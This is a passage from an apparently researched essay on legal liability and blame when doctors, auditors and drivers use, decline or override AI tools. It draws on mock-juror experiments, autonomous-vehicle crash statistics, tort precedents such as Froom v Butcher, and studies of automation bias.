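Newer studies don't settle the question, because they mostly compare using AI with relying on people. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that when software had flagged many unusual items in an audit, jurors saw more negligence if auditors used AI to choose which items to follow up than if members of the audit team chose them. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, a 2022 conference paper, also reports that AI can make a negligence verdict more likely. But Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, found that using AI helped an audit firm when jurors had reason to think the firm was too close to its client.

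People may also think less of doctors just for using AI. AlphaGalileo's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people judged physicians who were said to use AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even if they used it only for administration. The participants weren't deciding a lawsuit, but the finding suggests a jury might have some sympathy for a doctor who preferred to work without AI.

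Nurek and Kostopoulou's experiment had no version in which the doctor left the aid unused, but they asked the public how often doctors should use one. They gave 730 British adults a story in which a family doctor consults an NHS-approved program, which recommends a test to rule out a serious disease. After learning the diagnosis, 21% said doctors should always use such programs, 43% said frequently, 29% said sparingly and 7.5% said never. Most people therefore didn't think a doctor must use one every time.

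The same experiment included overrides that turned out harmless, which mock-juror studies never do. Before participants learned the diagnosis, they were about 20 points less satisfied, on a 100-point scale, with a doctor who rejected advice to order a noninvasive test. The gap was 17 points when the disease turned out not to be serious and about 31 points when it was serious. So people penalize an override even without a bad outcome, and a bad outcome increases the penalty. But satisfaction isn't the same as legal fault, and a patient may just like having the extra test.

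### The incentive not to consult

If people blame an override more than non-use, a doctor who fears being sued may prefer not to consult an AI. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, modeled this incentive mathematically. In their model, a doctor chooses between a standard and a nonstandard treatment, and can first consult an AI that is informative but sometimes wrong. She earns a fee for using it. If she gives the nonstandard treatment and the patient is harmed, she faces more liability if the AI had recommended the standard one, and less if it had agreed with her.

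When the doctor is almost certain which treatment is right, consulting the AI carries almost no risk. It will probably agree with her, and she collects the fee even though she learns little. As she becomes less certain, the AI is more likely to contradict her. If she would stick to her own choice anyway, the extra liability eventually outweighs the fee and she stops consulting it. She therefore uses the AI when she doesn't need it and may avoid it for patients it could have helped. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) quotes Dai as saying that the model predicts doctors will overuse AI "when they expect it to agree with their assessment".

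Dai and Singh also found that a more accurate AI can make the doctor *less* willing to consult it for some patients. The mock verdicts in the bleed case show how this could happen. Suppose that jurors treat a detector left off like no detector at all, as the 2021 experiments suggest they might, so that 56.3% side with the patient. Suppose also that a radiologist has already made up her mind and will ignore every flag. If the tool flags a share *q* of the bleeds she misses, her chance of losing a trial over one of them combines the verdicts for a bleed the AI had flagged (72.9%) and one it had missed too (50.0%):

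72.9% × q + 50.0% × (1 − q)

| What she does | Share of her misses flagged | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tool off | None | 56.3% |
| Runs either weaker Stockholm tool, ignores it | 3 of 24 | 52.9% |
| Runs the best Stockholm tool, ignores it | 17 of 24 | 66.2% |

If a radiologist runs a tool and ignores its output, she risks more blame than if she had left it off once the tool flags more than about 28% of her misses. A radiologist who will ignore the output anyway is therefore safer with a bad detector, because it will usually miss what she misses and so appear to support her reading.

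But few radiologists are that stubborn. Running the best tool becomes the safer choice if a radiologist acts on just four of its 17 correct flags, and a sensible one should expect to change her mind at least that often. The incentive to avoid the tool is strongest for a radiologist who is very sure of herself, or who thinks about the lawsuits she could lose by ignoring a flag but not the ones she would prevent by heeding one.

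Liability for *following* AI can also discourage doctors from consulting it. Under a US rule issued in 2024, healthcare providers who take federal money may not use clinical algorithms in ways that discriminate against patients. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a doctor who faces liability if she follows wrong advice about a patient from a group for which the AI is less accurate. She then consults it for fewer such patients. At higher levels of liability, her use rises again because the developer has a reason to make the AI more accurate for those patients.

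The evidence that real doctors think this way comes mainly from interviews. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians compared it with the drug-safety warnings in their electronic records, where they have to click to confirm that they have read each warning and the click becomes part of the medical record. They did not know whether opening an AI recommendation would also become evidence against them, and this uncertainty would make them avoid looking at it. One was equally wary of ticking a box to give the tool feedback, because if a patient came to harm and sued, "I don't know how this all goes down."

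Other doctors may worry less. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), which appears to cover ten of the same interviews, reports that three of the ten were concerned about how AI would change the ways doctors protect themselves from lawsuits. The doctors were also reacting to an imaginary tool, and might not do what they told interviewers they would.

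In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) found that 118 audit practitioners relied more on a decision aid's recommendations when the risk of a lawsuit was high. Fear of being sued may therefore make people more likely to follow a machine's advice once they have it, even if it also makes them reluctant to ask for it.

A professional who avoids a tool to keep a warning off the record also takes a legal risk, because in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's radiologist example, not using the tool may itself be negligent. Dai and Singh's two liability rules both depend on the treatment and what the AI recommended, and neither penalises a doctor for failing to consult it. Even when the AI's recommendation replaces the usual standard of care, doctors in their model avoid the AI less for some patients and more for others.

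A credible penalty for non-use would change the calculation. In the bleed example, leaving the best tool off would stop being the safer choice, even for the most stubborn radiologist, once it carried more than a 66% chance of losing in court. But if jurors blame non-use as little as Pezzo's students did, courts would have to make the penalty credible by instructing jurors that an available tool matters. A hospital could address the problem more directly by running the detector automatically on every head scan, so that radiologists don't have to decide whether to use it.

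## Drivers who do not use, or take over from, a safer system

Courts don't defer to drivers about what counts as careful driving. A driver who declines a self-driving mode can't rely on testimony that other drivers do the same, the way a radiologist who leaves a bleed detector off can rely on testimony from other radiologists, so the case against the driver depends heavily on how much safer the self-driving mode is.

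### How much safer driverless cars are

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares how often they crashed with an estimate of how often average human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

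| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These figures include every crash involving a Waymo vehicle, whoever caused it. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, while average drivers would have had about 93.

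Waymo produced these figures itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers read the crash reports and excluded crashes too minor for an ordinary person to have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's rate was below the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

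IIHS found an 81% reduction in injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo raises its human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

The IIHS comparison has limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that during the study Waymo did not carry passengers on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a collision. This may explain part of the reduction in injuries, but it can't explain the 68% reduction in crashes or why the cars hit so few pedestrians.

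TechSpot adds that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver can fairly object that the average doesn't describe her. But even if she crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study would be 37% lower than hers.

The most important limit of these figures is that nobody can buy one of the cars. The figures come from one company's fleet, which operates in areas the company has mapped. They show that an automated car can be much safer than a human driver, but they don't establish that a particular owner's car is much safer than its owner.

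### Cars that need supervision

The automation that most private owners can use is "Level 2", which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. In 2024, IIHS reported little evidence that this automation prevents crashes, based on studies of BMW and Nissan vehicles. A driver who leaves it off has therefore not clearly declined a safer option.

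Automatic emergency braking has a better record. It leaves the driver in control and acts only when a crash is close. A study by the research organisation MITRE found that it substantially reduces rear-end collisions, especially in newer cars.

Advocate Magazine's *Preventing a collision with the future* cites research in which about a quarter of drivers disabled standard driver-assistance features because they found them "annoying" or "distracting". A driver who switches off emergency braking and then runs into the car in front would face more blame than one who left Level 2 steering off, because the braking system is supported by evidence, takes no effort to leave on, and would have acted when she needed it.

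### Whether there should be a duty to engage it

Philosophers have gone further than lawyers here. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) starts from the principle that we should reduce deaths and injuries on the road if we can keep most of the benefits of car travel. Once self-driving cars are safer and cost about the same as ordinary ones, this principle counts against at least some ordinary driving. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that once driverless vehicles pose less risk to third parties, human drivers will be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots" and driving by hand should be illegal.

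This argument is powerful because it emphasizes third parties. A person may take up rock climbing because she enjoys it and accepts the danger. But a driver who steers for enjoyment also endangers the pedestrian in the recurring case, who gets none of that enjoyment.

A lawyer could make a similar argument without calling for a ban. If a private car matched Waymo's record, driving ten miles manually would add about a 1-in-32,000 chance of an injury crash. If each such crash did $100,000 of harm (an invented figure), the trip would carry about $3.10 of extra expected harm, which the driver could avoid by pressing a button. Under Hand's test, she should press it unless her freedom to steer is worth more than $3.10, and a court may be reluctant to give that freedom much weight when a stranger bears the risk.

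The opposing argument also has merit. A 1-in-32,000 chance is small, and the law lets people add risks of that sort all the time by choosing a heavier car or driving at night. Legislatures license people to drive by hand, so a court would be calling a state-approved activity careless even when the driver does it well. The reasonable man is not required to be the safest person available. *Freedom from Control, Freedom from Choice?*, an essay on autonomous vehicles and tort law, quotes a description of him as someone who takes decent care of others but still values his own life.

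Abbott would judge how the person drove, not the earlier decision to drive. If courts did the same but kept the ordinary human standard, the driver would not be liable for a crash that no careful person could have avoided.

Her reasons would matter, just as the radiologist's do. TechSpot has also reported that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. A driver who knows her car has a similar fault is sensible to take the wheel when she sees traffic cones, even if the car is far safer in general. A driver who steers by hand through a quiet town because she is bored has no comparable excuse.

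Courts usually judge drivers leniently if they make a poor choice in an emergency they did not create, but it may be unclear whether a driver who suddenly takes over from an automated system was in one. Suppose the car is already slowing for a pedestrian when the driver panics, grabs the wheel and hits him. She will say that she had only a second to decide, and the pedestrian's lawyer will say that there was no emergency until she interfered. The car's data may show whether it had started to brake, but she could not check the data before she acted.

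### The seat-belt defence

The closest precedent for declining a safety device in a car is not wearing a seat belt. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), another driver's negligence caused a head-on crash that injured Mr Froom, who was not wearing his belt. English law did not yet require him to. He disliked belts and had seen accidents in which a belt would have trapped the driver.

The Court of Appeal reduced Froom's compensation anyway. Lord Denning reasoned that the other driver's bad driving caused the accident, but that the injuries were partly caused by Froom not wearing a seat belt. He suggested a 25% reduction if a belt would have prevented the injury altogether, 15% if it would have made the injury a good deal less severe, and no reduction if it would have made no difference. Froom's sincere belief that belts were dangerous did not help him, because the court asked what a sensible person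 would have done.

Suppose a woman is steering by hand, with her car's self-driving mode off, when another driver runs a red light and hits her. The self-driving system would have detected him and braked. His lawyer could argue that she should bear part of her own loss, even though no statute required her to use the system and she honestly distrusted it.

The argument depends on the evidence for automation being as good as the evidence for seat belts. Denning could say that everyone knew, or ought to know, that belts were worth wearing, but nobody could say that yet about a private car's self-driving mode. Wearing a belt is also a much smaller imposition on the driver, because she stays in charge of the car.

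American courts have been less willing to accept the defence. New York's highest court allowed it in *Spier v. Barker* (1974) as a reason to reduce damages, but many states restrict or exclude evidence that an injured person wasn't wearing a belt. One objection is that a careless driver should not pay less because the person he hit happened not to be wearing one.

The pedestrian in the recurring case can't use this defence, because it only reduces what an injured person recovers for her own injuries. Not wearing a seat belt mostly endangers the person who declines it, while steering by hand also endangers everyone nearby. A closer comparison might be a driver who goes out at night with working headlights and leaves them off. But headlights make any driver safer, whereas a self-driving mode replaces the driver, so a court could accept a duty to use headlights without accepting a duty to use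 a self-driving mode.

### Dividing the fault

Froom's reduction is an example of comparative fault, under which a court divides responsibility by percentage. If the woman hit at the red light loses $400,000 and a jury finds her 25% at fault for steering by hand, she receives $300,000.

In many American states, she would receive nothing if the jury put her share of the fault at about half or more. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, generally bar a claim if the injured person's own negligence contributed at all. In those states, a duty to engage the self-driving mode could cost her the whole $400,000, so courts would have a good reason to hesitate before creating one.

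Comparative fault can also divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a 22-year-old woman. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, when it ran through a junction while the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which Tesla said overrode the system.

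The driver had trusted the car to watch the road while taking over part of its job, so he neither fully used the system nor fully declined it. His case shows that real jurors will divide the blame if the court lets them, which the mock jurors in the head-scan lawsuit couldn't do. But if a driver declines a system that would have worked, the manufacturer may bear little blame.

Prosecutors have also charged people for leaving an automated system in control. Streetsblog California's *How automakers can stop humans from over relying on automated safety tech* (2022) describes a driver whose car had its driver-assistance system on when it hit a Honda Civic and killed two people inside. He may have been the first person in the United States to face a felony charge for failing to take over from a widely sold system of this kind. Earlier, prosecutors charged an Uber test driver with negligent homicide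 after a 2018 crash in Arizona.

### What happened to pilots

Pilots faced this choice long before drivers did. In *The Illusion of Control*, Dinerstein (2024) notes that people have faced liability both for using an aircraft's autopilot and for not using it, though he names no cases. An early case involving autopilot use is *Brouse v. United States* (1949), in which an Army fighter on autopilot collided with a small private plane. A federal court in Ohio held that the fighter's pilot still had to keep a proper lookout.

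These two kinds of liability are compatible. A pilot can be careless either by leaving the autopilot unmonitored or by flying by hand when the autopilot would hold the aircraft steadier. In both cases, carelessness depends on whether the choice suited the conditions.

Pilots get far more help than drivers in deciding when to use automation. They train on the particular aircraft, and manuals and regulations set out when to use its automation. For example, aircraft need equipment that holds altitude automatically in much of the high-altitude airspace where they fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. A duty on drivers to use automation would be fairer if a regulator had published a similar list of conditions, such as dry motorways in daylight. Without one, drivers have to guess whether a jury will later think the weather was suitable for automation.

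In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because continuous use of automation could weaken their skills. A driver who may have to take over from her car could reasonably give the same reason for occasionally turning off the automation to practise on an empty road, though it would be a weak reason for practising outside a school.

### Who already treats manual driving as riskier

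The clearest example is the insurer Lemonade, which announced in January 2026 that it would cut its per-mile rate by about 50% whenever a Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was engaged, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). The discount began in Arizona, and Lemonade planned to add Oregon in February. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended the discount to Teslas with the older HW3 computer. A customer who steers by hand therefore pays about twice as much per mile as one who uses Full Self-Driving.

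Lemonade explains its 50% discount by saying that the system is "twice as safe". But its marketing relies on Tesla's own data, including a claim of seven times fewer major collisions. If Lemonade fully believed that figure and it applied to the claims it pays, the discount would look small.

The comparison also probably overstates the software's safety. Drivers choose when to engage it, and may choose easier roads. If a driver takes over because the software can't handle a situation, a crash a minute later may count as a manual one. The system also still needs a human supervisor, so the discounted miles reflect the safety of the driver and the software together.

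Other insurers are more cautious. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, doesn't think insurers can price automated miles differently from human ones until there is credible data on how often automated cars crash, how severe and expensive the crashes are, and what causes them.

Even if Lemonade's price reflects the risk accurately, it doesn't show that a driver is at fault. Insurers charge young drivers more without accusing each of them of carelessness. The price could still help a claimant, because the driver learns from it every month that an insurer with money at stake considers her steering the riskier option.

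British legislation comes close to making the same judgement. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A claimant could argue that Parliament has set the standard for these vehicles at or above the one courts apply to people. The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, a protection she loses if she steers. But the Act does not require her to use the system.

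The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 penalises a careless choice to use automation rather than a choice to decline it. An insurer need not compensate the person in charge of a car if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate.

### Blame for taking over and for not taking over

Psychologists have mostly studied people who used automation, so their results apply only indirectly to a driver who never switched it on. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran the closest experiment to a takeover in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They gave participants stories in which a car hit and killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a back-up driver, and either could be a person or a machine.

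In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the back-up driver swerved into the pedestrian. If the back-up driver was human, they took over from a machine that was driving safely. In the other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the back-up driver failed to swerve away. The table gives approximate ratings of the back-up driver out of 100, which combine blame and causal responsibility. They are calculated from the regression results for the first study, which had 786 participants.

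| What the back-up driver did | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Swerved into the pedestrian | 85 | 83 |
| Failed to swerve away | 76 | 59 |

Participants blamed a person severely for a disastrous takeover, but about as much as they blamed a machine for the same mistake. They gave the main driver, who had been on a safe course, only about 20 points of blame. They blamed a person who failed to take over from a faulty machine only slightly less than one who took over wrongly.

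When both drivers made a mistake, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. Much of the gap arose because participants blamed machines less when they had a human partner. In the second study, a fully automated car that hit the pedestrian received 75.6 points of blame, but a car whose human back-up driver had also failed to act received 59.5. Awad and colleagues worry that juries with this bias would be too lenient on manufacturers of faulty systems.

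That worry depends on how large the bias is. In the biggest of their five studies, with 2,000 participants, the gap between human and machine was 2.6 points, which was statistically significant but might be too small to change many verdicts.

Every takeover in the stories is also an obvious mistake. The driver steers into someone the car would have missed, and participants are not told why. None of the stories includes a driver who takes over for a good reason and crashes anyway, such as one who sees a ball roll into the road and swerves in case a child follows, though no child appears.

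### Crashes that drivers could hardly avoid

A driver may have the power to take over but be unable to use it in time. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people allow for this. They gave 250 participants a story about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed.

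The driver had been either paying full attention or distracted, briefly or for longer. Some distracted drivers had chosen to do something else, like looking for a podcast, while others had let their minds wander to dinner or a holiday. Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but they did not hold her less responsible for that reason or shift any blame to the car or its manufacturer. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

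Participants blamed daydreaming drivers about as much as those who had deliberately looked away. Blaming a driver who was reading the news instead of supervising the car is reasonable, because she caused her own inability to react. But minds wander during dull tasks whether people want them to or not, so blaming the daydreaming driver is another example of the moral crumple zone, in which the driver takes the blame for a job that people do badly.

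The finding that longer distractions made no difference is less secure. In the published description, the driver with the "long" daydream is inattentive for only "a few seconds", the same as the driver with the short one. If participants read that wording, the two conditions were not clearly different.

### Blame for merely having a choice

In those experiments, the driver failed to do their job. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) tested blame without such a failure. It found that people blame the owner of a self-driving car more for the car's mistake if the car merely has a manual mode.

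In one experiment that Dinerstein describes, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and severely hurts two people. Half the participants learned that the car could only drive itself. The others learned that it also had a manual mode and that the owner had chosen the autonomous one. The second group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. Stories about a robot surgeon, an AI radiologist and an automated stock picker gave similar results.

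The owner had picked the safer option, and people blamed her more for having had a worse one available.

A later experiment with 454 Americans tested possible reasons. This time the car injured a child, and participants learned that the AI was either as likely as a person to make a mistake or less likely. The manual mode made the owner seem more like a cause of the accident and made it easier to imagine that the accident would not have happened if she had been driving. Both beliefs were associated with more blame, and the manual mode raised blame even when the AI was the safer driver.

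Participants seem to compare the car at its worst with a person driving well, which is unfair to the owner. They picture an alert driver who sees the child and stops, but not the crashes that the same driver would have had on other days, which the safety figures include.

The same mistake could also increase the blame placed on someone who declines the system. If she hits a pedestrian while steering, she is plainly a cause of the crash, and people can easily imagine the car braking instead. What they imagine may be accurate, because an expert might be able to feed the car's recordings into its software and show what it would have done. The explanation that Arnestad and colleagues give for blaming people who use automation therefore also predicts blame for those who decline it, but their experiments did not test this prediction.

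### Why people might blame the human

There are at least two accounts of why blame shifts towards the human, and they have different implications for a driver who steers by hand. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, think it happens because people see AI as less autonomous than humans. Their four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, used stories about bank teams that made harmful lending mistakes, without revealing which team member was responsible. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

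Participants held the human more responsible even when they imagined themselves in that role, though people usually try to shift blame elsewhere. In the first study, the responsibility they took on rose from about 41 points to 48. This seemed to happen because the AI worked within limits set by others, so the human appeared to have the real discretion. The studies involved office decisions rather than driving or emergencies, and nobody declined the AI's help. But if people assign more responsibility to whoever has discretion, they should also assign a lot to a driver who uses it to switch the system off.

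Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found instead that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which the human and the machine each acted independently.

The two results may be compatible, because a machine that acts independently looks more autonomous than one on a team. The second result is more reassuring for a driver who steers by hand, at least for now. Nearly everybody still drives this way, so she breaks no norm. If most cars drove themselves, people might see her as they now see somebody who doesn't wear a seat belt, even if she drove as well as before.

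### How much the bind matters

A driver who can choose whether to let the car drive can therefore be blamed in several ways. If she lets it drive and it makes a mistake, people imagine she would have done better. If she is supposed to supervise it and reacts too slowly, they blame her for not taking over. If she takes over and hits somebody, they blame her for interfering, and a lawyer can argue that she was careless to steer at all.

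These risks are not equally likely, because a driver has fewer crashes to be blamed for in a safer car. At Waymo's rates, she would be in 3.77 injury crashes when driving by hand for every 0.67 with the car driving itself. Her expected blame would be lower with the car driving unless people blamed her more than five and a half times as much for each crash. These experiments don't suggest a difference that large. The calculation doesn't apply to Level 2 systems, which have no comparable safety record and which she is still responsible for supervising.

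A driver could escape most of this bind by buying a car with no manual mode, but few people seem to want one. When Arnestad and colleagues asked 97 Americans to choose between two self-driving cars, most wanted the one with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better than a person.

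## Whether fear of blame makes people defer too much

Fear of blame can also change what people do before anyone gets hurt. A driver who worries about being blamed for grabbing the wheel may leave the car in control even though she has seen a child it seems to have missed. Because the AI's flag is on file, a radiologist may order a follow-up scan she thinks is pointless. Both would be over-deferring, which means following a machine when their own evidence gives them good reason not to. If over-deference is common, the law could be discouraging the independent judgement people are there to provide.

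### From better machines to fewer doctors

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) give the most detailed warning about excessive deference. They assume that machine learning will one day diagnose some conditions demonstrably better than doctors. Doctors in American states with an ordinary negligence standard would then be acting unreasonably if they didn't use the machine, unless it was very expensive. In states that judge doctors by customary practice, the pressure to use it would come later, once most specialists had adopted it. A doctor who overrode the machine would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". There is a precedent in aviation, where a court may infer negligence if a pilot switches to manual control in a crisis.

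Hospitals would at first pay for both the machine and the doctors who check it, and they could save money only by employing fewer doctors. Each remaining doctor would check more diagnoses a day, less carefully, while facing the same liability as before. Froomkin and colleagues expect that either the doctors will rebel, their insurance premiums will use up much of the savings, or hospitals and insurers will remove them from the decision.

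Medical students would then avoid the specialty and its expertise would shrink, although training later machines would still require it. If a manufacturer built a sharper scanner, a radiologist could probably recognise a tumour on the new images straight away, but a system trained on the old ones would need a large new set of expert-labelled images. Sometimes the old system can do the labelling. If doctors photograph the same mole with an old and a new camera, they can use the old system's diagnosis to label the new photograph. Doing this with CT scans would expose a very large number of patients to extra radiation.

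The problem gets worse if machines also choose the treatment. If a system always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer, nobody finds out whether radiation would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues worry that nobody could be confident such a system was still good, or still improving, though they don't claim it would deteriorate. They call this part of their argument "the most speculative".

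Each step is open to challenge. Berz disputes the first, as described earlier. Froomkin and colleagues admit that the second doesn't depend much on liability, because hospitals might replace doctors to save money even if nobody sued. That replacement also hasn't happened yet. Froomkin and colleagues quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice to "stop training radiologists now", but Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, describe a shortage of radiologists.

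An early objection to the third step, published by Equitable Growth, was that doctors can't leave the process because they later decide whether a diagnosis was right. The objection is only partly right, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot was cancer without anyone rereading the scan. But doctors do biopsies only when somebody already suspects cancer, so they discover false alarms much sooner than missed tumours.

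Some early evidence suggests that skills can fade. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose hospitals introduced AI software that points out adenomas during colonoscopies. Among patients examined without the software, they found adenomas in 28.4% during the three months before its introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. If the skill loss is real, it came from routine use of the software and did not depend on fear of a lawsuit.

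### When a self-protecting clinician overrides

A simple model shows how liability could make a clinician too deferential. Suppose she disagrees with a machine, and *q* is the chance that the machine is wrong. If she overrides it, she makes a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, and a court then holds her liable with probability Lo. If she follows it, she makes a mistake with probability *q*, and a court then holds her liable with probability Lf. A clinician who wants only to avoid liability overrides when

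(1 − q) × Lo < q × Lf

which is the same as

q > Lo / (Lo + Lf)

If a person is as likely to be held liable for wrongly overriding the machine as for wrongly following it, she overrides it once she is more than 50% sure it is wrong. If she is three times as likely to be held liable for wrongly overriding it, she follows it until she is 75% sure it is wrong.

The mock verdicts on missed bleeds and cancers, which Brown University publicised, give a rough idea of the real threshold. In the table, Lo is the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient after the radiologist overrode a correct AI flag, and Lf is the share who did so after she agreed with an AI that had also missed the abnormality.

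| Case | Lo | Lf | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% | 59% |
| Brain bleed, error rates given | 48.8% | 34.0% | 59% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% | 55% |
| Lung cancer, error rates given | 73.1% | 56.4% | 56% |

At a threshold of 59%, a radiologist would follow a machine even if she thought it had a 55% chance of being wrong. She would be deferring too much, but only in a narrow range of close calls. Telling jurors the AI's error rates made them much more lenient toward the radiologist in the bleed case, but it reduced both figures by about a third, so the threshold stays the same. She would be less likely to lose in court but would have the same incentive to defer.

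This is only an illustration. The two figures come from different AI outputs, a flag and an all-clear, so they don't describe one radiologist's two choices about the same result. The formula also assumes that both mistakes do equal harm, which might be true of two dangerous drug doses but isn't true of most scans.

At the invented prices used earlier, a radiologist should dismiss a flag only if the chance of a bleed is below 1%. A radiologist who thought only about lawsuits would never dismiss a flag, since few patients are likely to sue over a follow-up that finds nothing. But if the AI cleared a scan and she slightly suspected a bleed, the same fear would make her override the AI. So fear of blame probably leads radiologists mostly to order extra tests, whatever the AI reports.

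Those tests don't have to be very wasteful. If the more careful of the two radiologists in the earlier example had followed up every flag she dismissed, the net loss would have been only $10 per scan across her 10,000 scans. The loss would be much greater if false alarms also led doctors to withhold t-PA from stroke patients who needed it.

Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that the resulting follow-up causes patients anxiety and discomfort. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the prediction that AI will increase defensive testing plausible but untested.

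### Auditors who expect a lawsuit

The clearest test of fear as a motive is a nearly twenty-year-old experiment by Gomaa and colleagues. The 118 audit practitioners they studied relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high, and also when there was a high risk that the client's own controls would miss errors. When both risks were high, the auditors became more aware of whether they could defend their decision legally, relied on the aid even more, and lost confidence in their own judgement.

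These auditors' reliance on the aid looks like self-protection. *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a seminar abstract of the experiment, reports that the researchers had deliberately made the aid's recommendation unrealistic. The auditors who relied on it most had little confidence in their final decisions but believed that using the aid would help them in court. People who follow an aid because they trust it should become more confident.

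Still, the experiment doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the only cause. Weak controls at the client also increased reliance on the decision aid, and an auditor might want more help with a difficult client even if nobody could sue. The auditors may also have mentioned the courtroom to justify a choice they had made for other reasons. In their daily work, however, they didn't rely much on decision aids, mainly because they doubted the aids' accuracy and had no refresher training.

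### Radiologists misled by wrong results

People also follow a machine's wrong recommendations when they have no blame to fear. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

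| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readings had no consequences for patients, so fear of a lawsuit is unlikely to explain the effect. The error rate was far higher than that of tools in clinical use, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary practice.

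The problem isn't limited to advice from machines. In another experiment in the same review, physicians given wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Training may not prevent the problem. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy, those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it couldn't show whether they would have done worse.

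One experiment comes close to separating automation bias from fear of blame. Two years before publishing the mock verdicts, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart (*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, 2023). The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from different AI programs, but the researchers had made up all the results, including 12 that were wrong. The researchers said they would delete the AI's results in one of these sessions and save them in the other two. In one of the two sessions with saved results, a box also marked anything the AI had called abnormal.

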